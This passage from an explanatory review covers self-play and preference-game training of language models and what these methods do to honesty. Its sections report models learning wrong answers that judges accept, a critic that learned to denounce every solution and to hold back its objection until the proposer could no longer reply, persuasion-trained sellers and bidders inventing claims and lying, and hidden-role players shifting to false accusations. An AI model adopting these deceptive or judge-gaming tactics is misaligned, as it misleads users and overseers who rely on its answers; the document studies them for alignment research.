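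They also compared SPIN after three rounds with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and with their own method, which bounds the values. The table shows each method's average score on four benchmarks, which did not include TruthfulQA.

| Model | Before | Supervised | SPIN | Bounded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

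SPIN's advantage over supervised fine-tuning almost disappears here, so the gains that Chen and colleagues reported may depend on the model and the benchmarks.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also raise a more basic problem. For some prompts, the model's answer is as good as the example or partly better, but SPIN still counts it as the loser. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which trains models to write spreadsheet formulas, notes that if the example is SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, plain SPIN penalises a correct answer. *FormulaSPIN* therefore runs both formulas and treats the pair differently if only the wording differs. This puts a correctness check back into the win signal for spreadsheets, but most questions that people ask a chatbot can't be settled by running a program.

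### Letting preferences decide

Preference games don't use example answers. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and the winner is whichever one people are judged to prefer.

The usual way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that gives every answer a single score, and the language model learns to write answers with high scores. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. Real preferences do not always follow this rule, as the psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1969.

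Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore proposed a different approach in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Their preference model looks at both answers together and estimates the probability P(y beats y′) that a randomly chosen rater would prefer y. The game then has three parts:

1. Both players receive the same prompt.
2. Each writes an answer without seeing the other's.
3. The first player's payoff is P(y beats y′), and the second player's is 1 − P(y beats y′).

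Since both players have the same options, the value of the game is ½. An equilibrium strategy is preferred at least half the time against every other strategy, and is sometimes called a von Neumann winner. Unlike a debater, a player cannot point out errors in the other's answer, so the rater has to notice them unaided.

Several methods look for this equilibrium. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD, in which the model plays against a blend of itself and the original model. They proved that it converges for a simplified model that stores a separate probability for every possible answer, and they tested practical versions on summarising text. Swamy and colleagues (2024) developed Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) for tasks with many steps, and tried it on robotics and games.

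Wu and colleagues designed SPPO, a similarly named method, for fine-tuning large language models. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters estimates how often each one beats the others. In the ideal version of the update, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

q(y) × exp(η × W(y)),

where q(y) is the old probability, W(y) is the answer's win rate against the old model, and η sets the size of the step. The practical version trains ln[p(y)/q(y)] to match η(W(y) − ½), so answers that win more than half their comparisons become more likely.

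Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct using 60,000 prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare answers, its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose by over 11 points to 28.5%, after a correction for length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 38.8% after the same kind of training. Like the training, the benchmark therefore scores answers by whether they are preferred.

### A popular falsehood takes the whole equilibrium

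Suppose someone asks why aeroplane wings produce lift. One answer repeats the well-known falsehood that the air above the wing speeds up to meet the air below because it has farther to travel. A duller answer correctly explains how the wing turns the air downwards. A third, vague answer says only that it depends on the wing. Each entry in the table is the probability that raters prefer the answer in the row to the answer in the column.

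| | Falsehood | Truth | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Falsehood** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Truth** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Vague answer** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In a preference game where 60% of raters prefer a falsehood to the truth, the falsehood scores 0.1 more than the truth whatever the opponent writes. The only equilibrium is for both players to give the false answer every time, and a majority of 51 to 49 would have the same effect. In SPIN's game, by contrast, a misconception found in 8% of the examples ends up in 8% of the answers.

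Training would reach this point gradually. If the model starts out nine times as likely to tell the truth as the falsehood, and η is 10, each round of the ideal SPPO update multiplies the odds of the falsehood against the truth by e^(10 × 0.1) ≈ 2.7. After five rounds, the falsehood is about 16 times as likely as the truth, so a model that knows how wings work would have learned to say something it does not believe.

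In practice, Nash learning also penalises the model for moving away from the original, which preserves some of the truth. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty gives the game a single equilibrium. There, the odds of the falsehood against the truth are the original odds multiplied by e^(0.1/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 3 to 10, so the truth still leads, but only because the original model told it and the penalty was strong. With τ = 0.02, the falsehood again leads by 16 to 1. SPPO has no penalty for moving away from the original, because it measures each step from the previous version. For that reason, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) classifies it as a special case of Nash learning.

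Preference games can favour truth if the raters recognise it. If the raters understood aerodynamics, the first two answers might swap places, and the same training would teach the model to give the correct explanation every time. But most raters must prefer the correct answer to every alternative the model can write. A single false answer that most of them like better is enough to displace it, and training rewards the model for finding such answers.

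### When preferences go in circles

Now suppose the raters become suspicious of neat explanations and prefer the vague answer to the falsehood 55 to 45. The other comparisons stay the same.

| | Falsehood | Truth | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Falsehood** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| **Truth** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Vague answer** | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The falsehood beats the truth by a margin of 0.1 above an even split, the truth beats the vague answer by 0.2, and the vague answer beats the falsehood by 0.05. Each answer loses to another, so the players have to mix, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a cycle of three, the equilibrium probability of each answer is proportional to the margin between the other two. The falsehood therefore appears in 4 out of 7 answers, the vague answer in 2 and the truth in 1. Each of the three then wins exactly half the time against the mixture.

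The share of true answers can change even when nobody changes their mind about the true answer. For example, if the vague answer's lead over the falsehood grew from 0.05 to 0.2, the share of true answers would rise from 14% to 40%.

Such cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Condorcet's paradox in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority choices. They also prove that, if no comparison is tied, scores can reproduce the majority's choices whenever there is no cycle.

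### What the theorems guarantee

A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each other answer. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, the preference game has an equilibrium with a single answer exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, and that this equilibrium is then unique. This property is called Condorcet consistency, and ordinary training with a reward model lacks it. In their example, two of five raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other three rank them C, A, B. Nash learning selects C, which wins both of its comparisons three to two. A fitted reward model scores A highest, since A has the better average rank.

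The example does not specify which answer is true. If C is true, Nash learning selects the true answer and the reward model does not. If C is a falsehood that three raters find appealing, the reverse happens. Condorcet consistency guarantees that the method follows the majority's preference, so it helps honesty only as far as the majority can tell what is true.

A related guarantee covers cases without a Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group. Liu, Long and colleagues show that the equilibrium uses only answers from this set. The set contains all three answers in the second table but only the falsehood in the first, where the theorem therefore guarantees that the truth never appears.

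Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked how far these results depend on using the raw preference probability as the payoff. They found that a Condorcet winner remains the only equilibrium whenever losing a majority comparison gives a lower payoff than a tie and winning one gives at least the payoff of a tie. To keep the equilibrium inside the Smith set, a win by any margin, such as 60–40, must also raise the payoff above that of a tie by as much as a loss by the same margin lowers it. This keeps the game symmetric, meaning that both players face the same payoffs.

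A preference model can misjudge the size of every majority without affecting the equilibrium, provided it gets the direction right. This makes the method robust to noise but very sensitive near an even split. If raters prefer the truth 51 to 49 and the preference model estimates 49 to 51, the equilibrium can switch from always true to always false. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticises SPPO for taking these margins at face value and adjusts them according to how similar the two answers are in meaning. This changes how strongly training responds to a comparison but adds no information about which answer is correct.

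Liu, Long and colleagues see mixed equilibria as a benefit, because a model that varies its answers can represent minority views. They also show that mixing should be common when many answers are possible. If raters rank answers at random, with no answer too heavily favoured, the chance of a Condorcet winner (an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative) shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows. With three raters, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers. But raters judging a factual question may agree far more than random ranking assumes, and an appealing wrong answer can then beat all the others.

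Variety also means something different for facts than for opinions. A model that recommends different novels to different people may be representing their tastes fairly, but one that explains lift correctly one time in seven and falsely four times in seven is contradicting itself, so some of those answers are dishonest whatever it believes.

Even for opinions, a mixed equilibrium need not give each answer in proportion to the share of people who hold it. Shi and colleagues call an exact match preference matching, and prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee it, even when the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters perfectly. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% the other, a matching model would give the first answer 60% of the time, but the game's equilibrium gives it every time.

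## Judges and audiences that reward what convinces

In a preference game, a true answer wins only if most raters like it better than every alternative. Many recent training methods instead ask a language model whether an answer is correct, without giving it a correct answer for comparison. What the model being trained learns from such a reference-free judge depends on how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

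Suppose the judge accepts 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Solving a problem then raises a model's acceptance rate by 31 percentage points. When the model can't solve the problem, training still rewards it for learning which wrong answers the judge accepts, which can raise the rate by up to 35 points.

### A judge that grades its own model

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* measures this second effect. The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in words, and a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. Each round of self-play had three steps:

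1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model, now acting as judge, read each answer and accepted or rejected it without seeing the correct one.
3. Direct preference optimization (DPO) made an accepted answer more likely and a rejected answer to the same question less likely.

Two answers competed for one reward, and neither could criticise the other. The model also had to answer in a fixed format that left little room for reasoning. This was done to give training plenty of mistakes to work with, and the model was wrong about four times in five.

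The experiment also measured accuracy with a program that compared each final number with the solution in the dataset. The judge never saw the result and training never used it, so the model could improve on this check only by being correct more often. On 1,319 test questions, two rounds of self-play raised the judge's pass rate from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

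Almost all of the increase came from wrong answers. In the most conservative of the three runs, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards, while its acceptance of correct answers stayed at about 96%. The advantage of correct answers over wrong ones shrank from 31 percentage points to 6.

A control run changed only the reward, which the model earned for passing the hidden check instead of the judge. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

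The accepted mistakes were arithmetic errors in shorter, neatly laid out solutions, not formatting tricks, and judges that had played no part in training accepted them too. A Llama judge accepted 57% of wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Requiring all three judges to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers in the most conservative run. When the experiment used this unanimous verdict as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and a fourth judge not used in training accepted 85% of its wrong answers, up from 56%. If every judge responds to how plausible a solution looks, adding more judges only measures plausibility again.

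A judge can't overstate a model's accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. When the experiment let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was 84%, so the judge could overstate it by at most 16 points, and it overstated it by 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, where the model was right 89% of the time, the judge slightly understated its accuracy. The outcome also varies between runs. With a Gemma model in place of Qwen, three of five runs showed the inflation.

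### Making the judge answer first

A judge told to work out the answer itself and to reject the candidate if unsure still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a sample of 128 questions. The same judge accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. It could see the candidate in both cases.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 48, and the candidate reaches 42 by a tidy series of steps. A judge that tries to recompute the steps as it reads them is likely to follow them to 42, while one that wrote down its own answer of 48 before reading them will notice the difference.

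If the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the candidate's, a wrong candidate passes only when the judge happens to make the same mistake, which can't happen more often than the judge makes mistakes. The judge solved 93% of these problems alone, so it should accept at most about 7% of wrong candidates. It accepted 71.9%, about ten times that limit, which shows that the candidate was influencing the calculation that was supposed to check it.

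Having the judge answer first also works as a training reward. When the judge had to solve each problem without seeing the candidate answer at all, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, and self-play no longer inflated its verdicts. The model did not learn to mislead the judge, but its accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem. In a test on programming tasks, a model wrote 16 programs for each task and submitted the one its judge liked best. A judge with eight billion parameters passed the submitted programs at a rate 37.8 percentage points above their true pass rate. Having the judge write its own solution first cut this gap to 22.7 points. With a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the same rule increased the gap from 58.8 points to 63.7, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The remedy is therefore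 poorly suited to debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed for questions the judge cannot answer alone.

### A judge who sees genuine quotations

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested whether training debaters can help a judge in that position. Their questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Guan and Hou also used. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge could read only the passages they quoted, with genuine quotations verified against the text.

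One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then replied. The judge, a GPT-4 Turbo model fine-tuned on human verdicts, picked a winner and gave a confidence score. Arnesen and colleagues first trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters to imitate existing debates. They then had it debate itself, sampled alternative speeches at each turn, and used DPO to favour those that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side.

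The trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy when two copies debated rose by four percentage points. This gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (433 questions, p < 10⁻⁶). Neither the judge nor the debaters received the correct answers during self-play.

For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained "consultants", models that argue for one assigned answer without an opponent. The judge sided with the untrained consultant 36% of the time and the trained one about half the time, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. They also showed the judge two consultants, one for each answer. The table gives the judge's average accuracy over all stages of training.

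| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore comes from the judge seeing the case for both answers, since the consultants never replied to each other. Debates with only one speech per side, which allow no replies, were also as accurate as full debates. Irving and colleagues had expected refutation to defeat lies, but it seems to have done little here.

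Training changed how the models used evidence. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the untrained ones. The trained consultants quoted about 70% less, although this trend was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech was repeated from the first. The debaters' methods also worked on an untrained GPT-4o judge, whereas the consultants' methods carried over less well. Debaters probably have more reason to quote evidence because an unsupported claim looks weaker next to an opponent's supported one.

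Truth can affect the verdict because a debater can select a misleading quotation but can't make up a sentence that the story doesn't contain. The side with more genuine support therefore has more to show. In Milgrom and Roberts's theory of disclosure, opposed parties similarly bring out facts that they can hide but not forge. Debaters can still misrepresent what a real quotation means. In a sample debate about why a family is travelling through space, one debater quoted a character complaining that the "'23 models" were never any good as proof that the family was travelling for money.

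The experiment does not show that the model became more honest, because the model debated both sides of each training question and was rewarded for arguing persuasively for either answer, right or wrong. The judge became more accurate because the wrong answer was harder to defend. In the original debate proposal, by contrast, the debaters choose their answers.

### Rewarding wins instead of correct verdicts

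Arnesen and colleagues' self-play never used the correct answers. A developer who has them could reward correct verdicts directly instead of rewarding wins. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards on the same kind of debate.

Reedi and colleagues changed only the prompts that told the debaters how to argue, not the debaters' weights. Their method, DebateQD, started with 35 prompts in seven styles, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the prompts competed in a tournament, DebateQD discarded the lower-ranked half of each style, and a language model wrote new variants of the rest. After 20 generations, the researchers tested the best 15 prompts on new questions.

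Under the persuasion objective, a prompt scored by winning debates, whichever side it argued. Under the truth objective, two prompts scored together when their debate led the judge to the correct answer. Everything else was the same. The judge could not read the story and saw at most 600 words of argument.

Reedi and colleagues mainly report the generalisation gap, which is the judge's accuracy on the training questions minus its accuracy on new ones. Suppose the judge scores 80% in training and 65% on new questions with one set of prompts, and 70% and 66% with another. The second set has a much smaller gap (4 points against 15), but its accuracy on new questions is only one point higher.

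Prompts selected for persuasion had gaps up to 13.94% smaller than prompts selected for truth, and they did better in 83% of the combinations of model size and number of questions. They were often at least as accurate on new questions. One exception was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 100 questions, where the truth objective had a slight advantage.

Some of these training sets had only three, five or ten questions. With three questions and their answers, it is easy to find prompts that help the judge on those questions but not on others. Selecting prompts by wins doesn't use the answers, so there is less to memorise. The experiment is good evidence that small sets of labelled questions lead to overfitting, but weaker evidence that competition brings out the truth.

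Reedi and colleagues also found that prompts with higher tournament ratings led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.892 in one setting. That figure includes a control style called inept persuasion, for which they deliberately kept the worst prompts. A group of debaters that both lose and confuse the judge would produce a strong correlation even if winning and accurate verdicts were only weakly related among the competent debaters.

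In an example with 100 questions, rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. One of the original deception prompts was "You invent data." Every prompt had to argue for both correct and incorrect answers, so none was rewarded for being right. The judge could benefit only because the story usually supports better arguments for the correct answer, and a debater that invents its material does not depend on the story. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use the persuasion objective alone, because it can encourage deception.

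### A critic that points to the error

The debates about stories measure how well the judge does. When a developer trains a model to answer questions, the accuracy of the model's answers matters more. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies how people can supervise capable AI systems, examined this in 2026 with a substitute for reinforcement learning.

For each question, a model (usually Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some experiments, 20 rebuttals of each critique. After reading each exchange, a weaker model judged how likely the solution was to be correct. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer always submitted the solution the judge rated highest out of n, and the critic always chose the most damaging of m critiques. Raising n or m imitates the pressure that training would put on the proposer or the critic, without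 changing any weights.

The 28 questions were programming tasks, mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean, and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Without a critic, choosing solutions the judge rated highly raised the judge's approval on the programming tasks and proofs but lowered accuracy. On the puzzles it raised accuracy by about 20 points, so a judge can be useful without a critic when its mistakes are hard to exploit.

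Adding a critic repaired most of the damage on programming and proofs. The judge approved fewer solutions, and those it approved were more often correct. This makes sense when the judge can see the whole solution, because it may miss a faulty line in a program but recognise the fault once a critic quotes it. Adding a rebuttal helped further with programs and puzzles but made the proofs worse. Giving the proposer more time to think, with no opponent, accounted for the gains on proofs but not for those on programs and puzzles.

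Accuracy was almost the same whether the critic simply followed its instructions or chose its most damaging critique. If this holds for real training, much of the benefit of debate would come from having a second model look for errors, and little from self-play. Arcadia Alignment cautions that the questions may have been too easy, or the pressure on the proposer too weak, to reveal the benefit of a stronger critic. The method also treats each question separately, so it can't show a model learning a trick that works on every question.

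Such tricks are a particular risk for the critic. A debater in the original proposal may agree with the other side, but a critic whose reward depends on the judge rejecting the solution cannot win honestly when the solution is correct. In reinforcement learning on competition mathematics with a weak judge, one critic learned to condemn every solution emphatically. When it had two turns, it first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising.

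These two results are compatible because training responds to differences in reward. Suppose the critic has made the judge so suspicious that it accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are then almost useless to a reader, but a correct solution is still more than three times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so the proposer learns to solve problems while the critic learns to mislead the judge. Those runs used a single random seed, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

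### Audiences that see only the message

A judge in these debates at least has a story or a program to which the claims must correspond. A buyer reading an advertisement often has nothing but the advertisement. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for such audiences in three settings:

- In sales, the model reads a real product description from Amazon and writes a sales pitch.
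- In elections, it reads a candidate's biography and writes a campaign statement.
- On social media, it reads a news article and writes a post about it.

For each item, the model, either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote two competing texts under instructions to remain truthful. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who read the two texts without seeing the source material, commented on them and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the text that most of the audience chose and discarded the other. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

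To measure deception, El and Zou gave GPT-4o the source material and the finished text and asked whether the text misrepresented its source. They also counted populist rhetoric for elections and encouragement of harmful behaviour for social media. They repeated each measurement three times and checked GPT-4o's labels against human ones.

They summarise the results as a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement on social media with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales figure means the trained model's pitches won 56.3% of comparisons with the untrained model's, where equal pitches would win 50%, and nothing was actually sold. The deception figures are relative increases, often from a low starting point. Some of the pairs combine different experiments. For example, the 4.9% gain in vote share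 came from Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen.

The table therefore shows gains and costs from the same runs, using the version of training that included the audience's comments.

| Contest | Model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Misleading texts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
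| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six runs. In sales, Llama made about three more misleading pitches per thousand, an increase that would be easy to miss in practice. On social media, Qwen's rate of deception nearly tripled, while Llama's fell even though it won more comparisons. Competing for an audience therefore seems to make deception more common but not inevitable. El and Zou mainly compare trained models with untrained ones. Training a model on randomly chosen texts would show how much of the change comes from the audience's choices and how much from fine-tuning itself.

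The individual examples show small inventions. After training, a pitch for a watch case described its soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A post about a bombing reported 80 deaths, where the article said at least 78. Readers who can't see the source would respond the same way whether or not these claims were true.

Simulated audiences leave out most of what punishes deception in real markets. Their members choose once and never receive the product, so they can't return it, leave a bad review or remember the seller. No journalist or rival candidate checks the claims. The same language model also plays all 20 members, so they may share its preferences. To test whether the preferences were realistic, El and Zou showed pairs of sales texts to human participants, who chose the trained Llama model's text over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).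 Real people therefore respond to the style that the simulated buyers rewarded, at least in sales, but the test didn't measure whether they would keep responding to it after being misled.

### Bidders who know they are lying

El and Zou's models may sometimes have filled gaps by mistake, as language models often do. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a contest, the Bidding Arena, in which false claims are easier to recognise as lies. Two agents compete for a contract, and each receives a private profile stating its true abilities, costs and delivery times. GPT-4o plays the client, who reads only what the bidders say and chooses a winner. A separate copy of GPT-4o, the auditor, compares the bids with the private profiles but has no influence on the result.

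The auditor measures deception in three ways. The deception rate is the share of sessions with at least one false claim. The intensity is the average number of distinct false claims per session, and the density is the share of speaking turns that contain a false claim.

Ying and colleagues ran 50 scenarios with six models. Like Reedi and colleagues, they changed the agents' instructions instead of their weights. After each session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its strategy. In the neutral condition it could draw any lesson. In the honesty-guided condition it had to look for truthful strategies, and in the deception-guided condition for misleading ones.

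The agents deceived often from the beginning, making false claims in 84% to 94% of single-turn sessions even without permission to lie. The next table shows what happened when they revised their strategies under the same condition.

| Model | Bids won, before → after | Turns with a false claim, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |
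| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |

All six models won more often and lied in more of their turns. This doesn't show that the lies won the contracts, because the agents may also have learned to address the client's needs better. The agents started with win rates of 2% to 10%, although two equally good bidders would each win half the time on average. Something else seems to have held them back, such as weak profiles or a client that often chose nobody.

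In the honesty-guided condition, instructing agents to win honestly did not make them honest when the client could not tell true claims from false ones. Gemini won every bid and lied in only about 40% of its turns, but Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 in the neutral condition. Ying and colleagues attribute the increase to the greater rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but their measure counts deceptive claims, so these agents told more lies, concentrated in fewer turns.

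Ying and colleagues then took strategies developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won in all nine, while honesty-guided Qwen won in about two thirds. An honest strategy depends on what the bidder can really offer, which varies by contract, whereas a deceptive bidder can promise early delivery on any contract. However, nine scenarios is a small sample, and the difference for Qwen is three contracts.

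Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, a term from biology for a strategy that a few newcomers playing differently cannot displace. Their experiment can't establish that, because they limited the evolution to a single revision to avoid confusing it with long-term drift. It does provide unusually direct evidence that the false claims are lies. In 80% of turns in the neutral condition, Gemini's reflections show it choosing deception. When asked to assess their own behaviour, agents in the neutral and honesty-guided conditions recognised every deception that the auditor found. In the deception-guided condition, Gemini and Qwen recognised only about two thirds and described some of the rest as strategic necessities.

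### When the convincing answer is the true one

As in the debate about a hidden coin, honesty can have an advantage only if the facts limit what a liar can say or change how the judge responds to it. Requiring quotations to come from the story limits what a liar can say, while a judge that has already solved the problem responds differently to false claims.

Evidence helps only if someone uses it. The experiments use different tasks and models, so any comparison is rough, but they follow a pattern.

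| | Nobody replies or argues the other side | An opponent argues back |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge cannot check the claims** | Sales, elections and social media: deception rose in most runs | Bidders who could question each other still lied in at least 80% of sessions |
| **Judge can check some of the claims** | Consultants: the judge's accuracy did not improve. Programs and proofs: accuracy fell | Debates over stories: the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. Programs and proofs with a critic: accuracy recovered |

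The bidders in the top right corner could cross-examine each other, but neither had seen the other's profile, so a rival could point out a contradiction but could not prove that a promised delivery date was impossible. The consultants in the bottom left corner could quote the story as easily as the debaters, but without a rival they had little reason to. The self-grading judge on school mathematics belongs in the same corner. It could solve 93% of the problems, but nothing made it use that ability until it had to answer each problem before grading.

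The visual puzzles are an exception, since accuracy there rose without a critic. It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires zero-sum training. Arcadia Alignment's critic helped without any pressure to win, and the debaters' advantage over a pair of consultants was only two points. None of the experiments varied the evidence while holding everything else fixed. Two of them could be repeated to test whether honesty is rewarded only when the facts constrain the speaker or the judge. If so, the four-point gain from Arnesen and colleagues' training should shrink or disappear when invented quotations are allowed, and El and Zou's trained sellers should invent less when the audience can read the product description.

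## What training to win does to honesty outside the game

El and Zou measured deception in the same kinds of task they had trained their models on. The harm would be greater if a model that had learned to exaggerate in sales pitches also misled people who asked it for ordinary help. The case for debate depends on a model keeping the honesty it learns in the contest afterwards. Researchers have to test models outside the game to see whether either habit carries over.

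### Training on hidden-role games

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, ran such a test with games in which some players have to conceal who they are. In each game, a small hidden side plays against a majority that doesn't know who its members are. They trained Qwen3 models, mainly one with four billion parameters, on three games:

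- **Werewolves:** Two werewolves kill a player every night, and everyone votes to execute a suspect every day. One of the four villagers, the Seer, can check one player's identity each night.
- **Undercover:** Four players share a secret word, and two others hold a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". Everyone describes their own word and then votes somebody out.
- **Insider:** One player knows a word that the others try to guess by asking yes/no questions. The others then vote on who knew it.

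The rules alone decide who wins, so nobody has to judge the conversation. Training had two stages:

1. The model learned to imitate the winners' turns in 292 games that GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B had played.
2. The model then took one seat and learned by reinforcement. Frozen copies of the imitation-trained model filled its teammates' seats, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side.

In the second stage, the model played each starting position eight times, and the average result was the baseline. He and colleagues treat the model after 180 updates as their main result and continued to 240 updates to see the effect of longer training. The table shows how often the model won when it controlled a whole team against Gemma.

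| Qwen3-4B | The three training games | Three new hidden-role games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |

He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model controlling both sides. After 40 updates it won 68.6% of the training games against Gemma, about the same share as the single-seat model at that stage, although it had never played Gemma in training. Near update 90 it collapsed and wrote until it hit the length limit, and restarting it didn't help. SPIRAL's models had collapsed into very short replies when Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines for each seat. He and colleagues did score the two teams separately, so that cannot explain this collapse. They report no honesty results for the self-play model.

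### How the deception changed

Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the trained players' public speeches in the main run. Its input included every player's role and private information but not which version of the model was speaking. The table gives the share of the hidden side's speeches that contained each kind of deception.

| | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
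| Accuses a player it knows to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| States something it knows to be false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Tells a white lie, such as feigned agreement | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

Training to win almost doubled the rate of false accusations and roughly halved the rate of known falsehoods. He and colleagues suggest that the model shifted toward accusations that the game record cannot refute. In one game of Resistance, where spies secretly sabotage missions, a spy said of a loyal player that "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious". The spy knew that Robert was loyal, but no vote or mission result can contradict a remark about how suspicious he looks, whereas a false claim about a past vote is easy to check. The game record works like the genuine quotations in Arnesen and colleagues' debates, except that here the deception moved to claims the evidence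 doesn't cover.

The fall in known falsehoods is less certain than it looks in the table, because those figures leave out Undercover, where the hidden players pretend to hold the majority's word. After 180 updates, the hidden players copied the majority's description in half of their speeches. He and colleagues checked 40 of Claude's labels by hand and found all 16 of the false accusations and white lies correctly labelled, but give no such figure for known falsehoods. The changes in voting and copying recurred when they repeated the training ten times in a lighter form, but they report the deception labels only for the main run.

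### From the games to ordinary dialogue

He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, a test Su and colleagues introduced in 2025, to see whether the habits carried over. The model plays an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product, from the person it is talking to. GPT-6-Luna played that person in 290 dialogues and also judged the model's answers. Concealing the problem or being vague about it counted as a partial lie.

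| | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright falsification | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |
| Partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |

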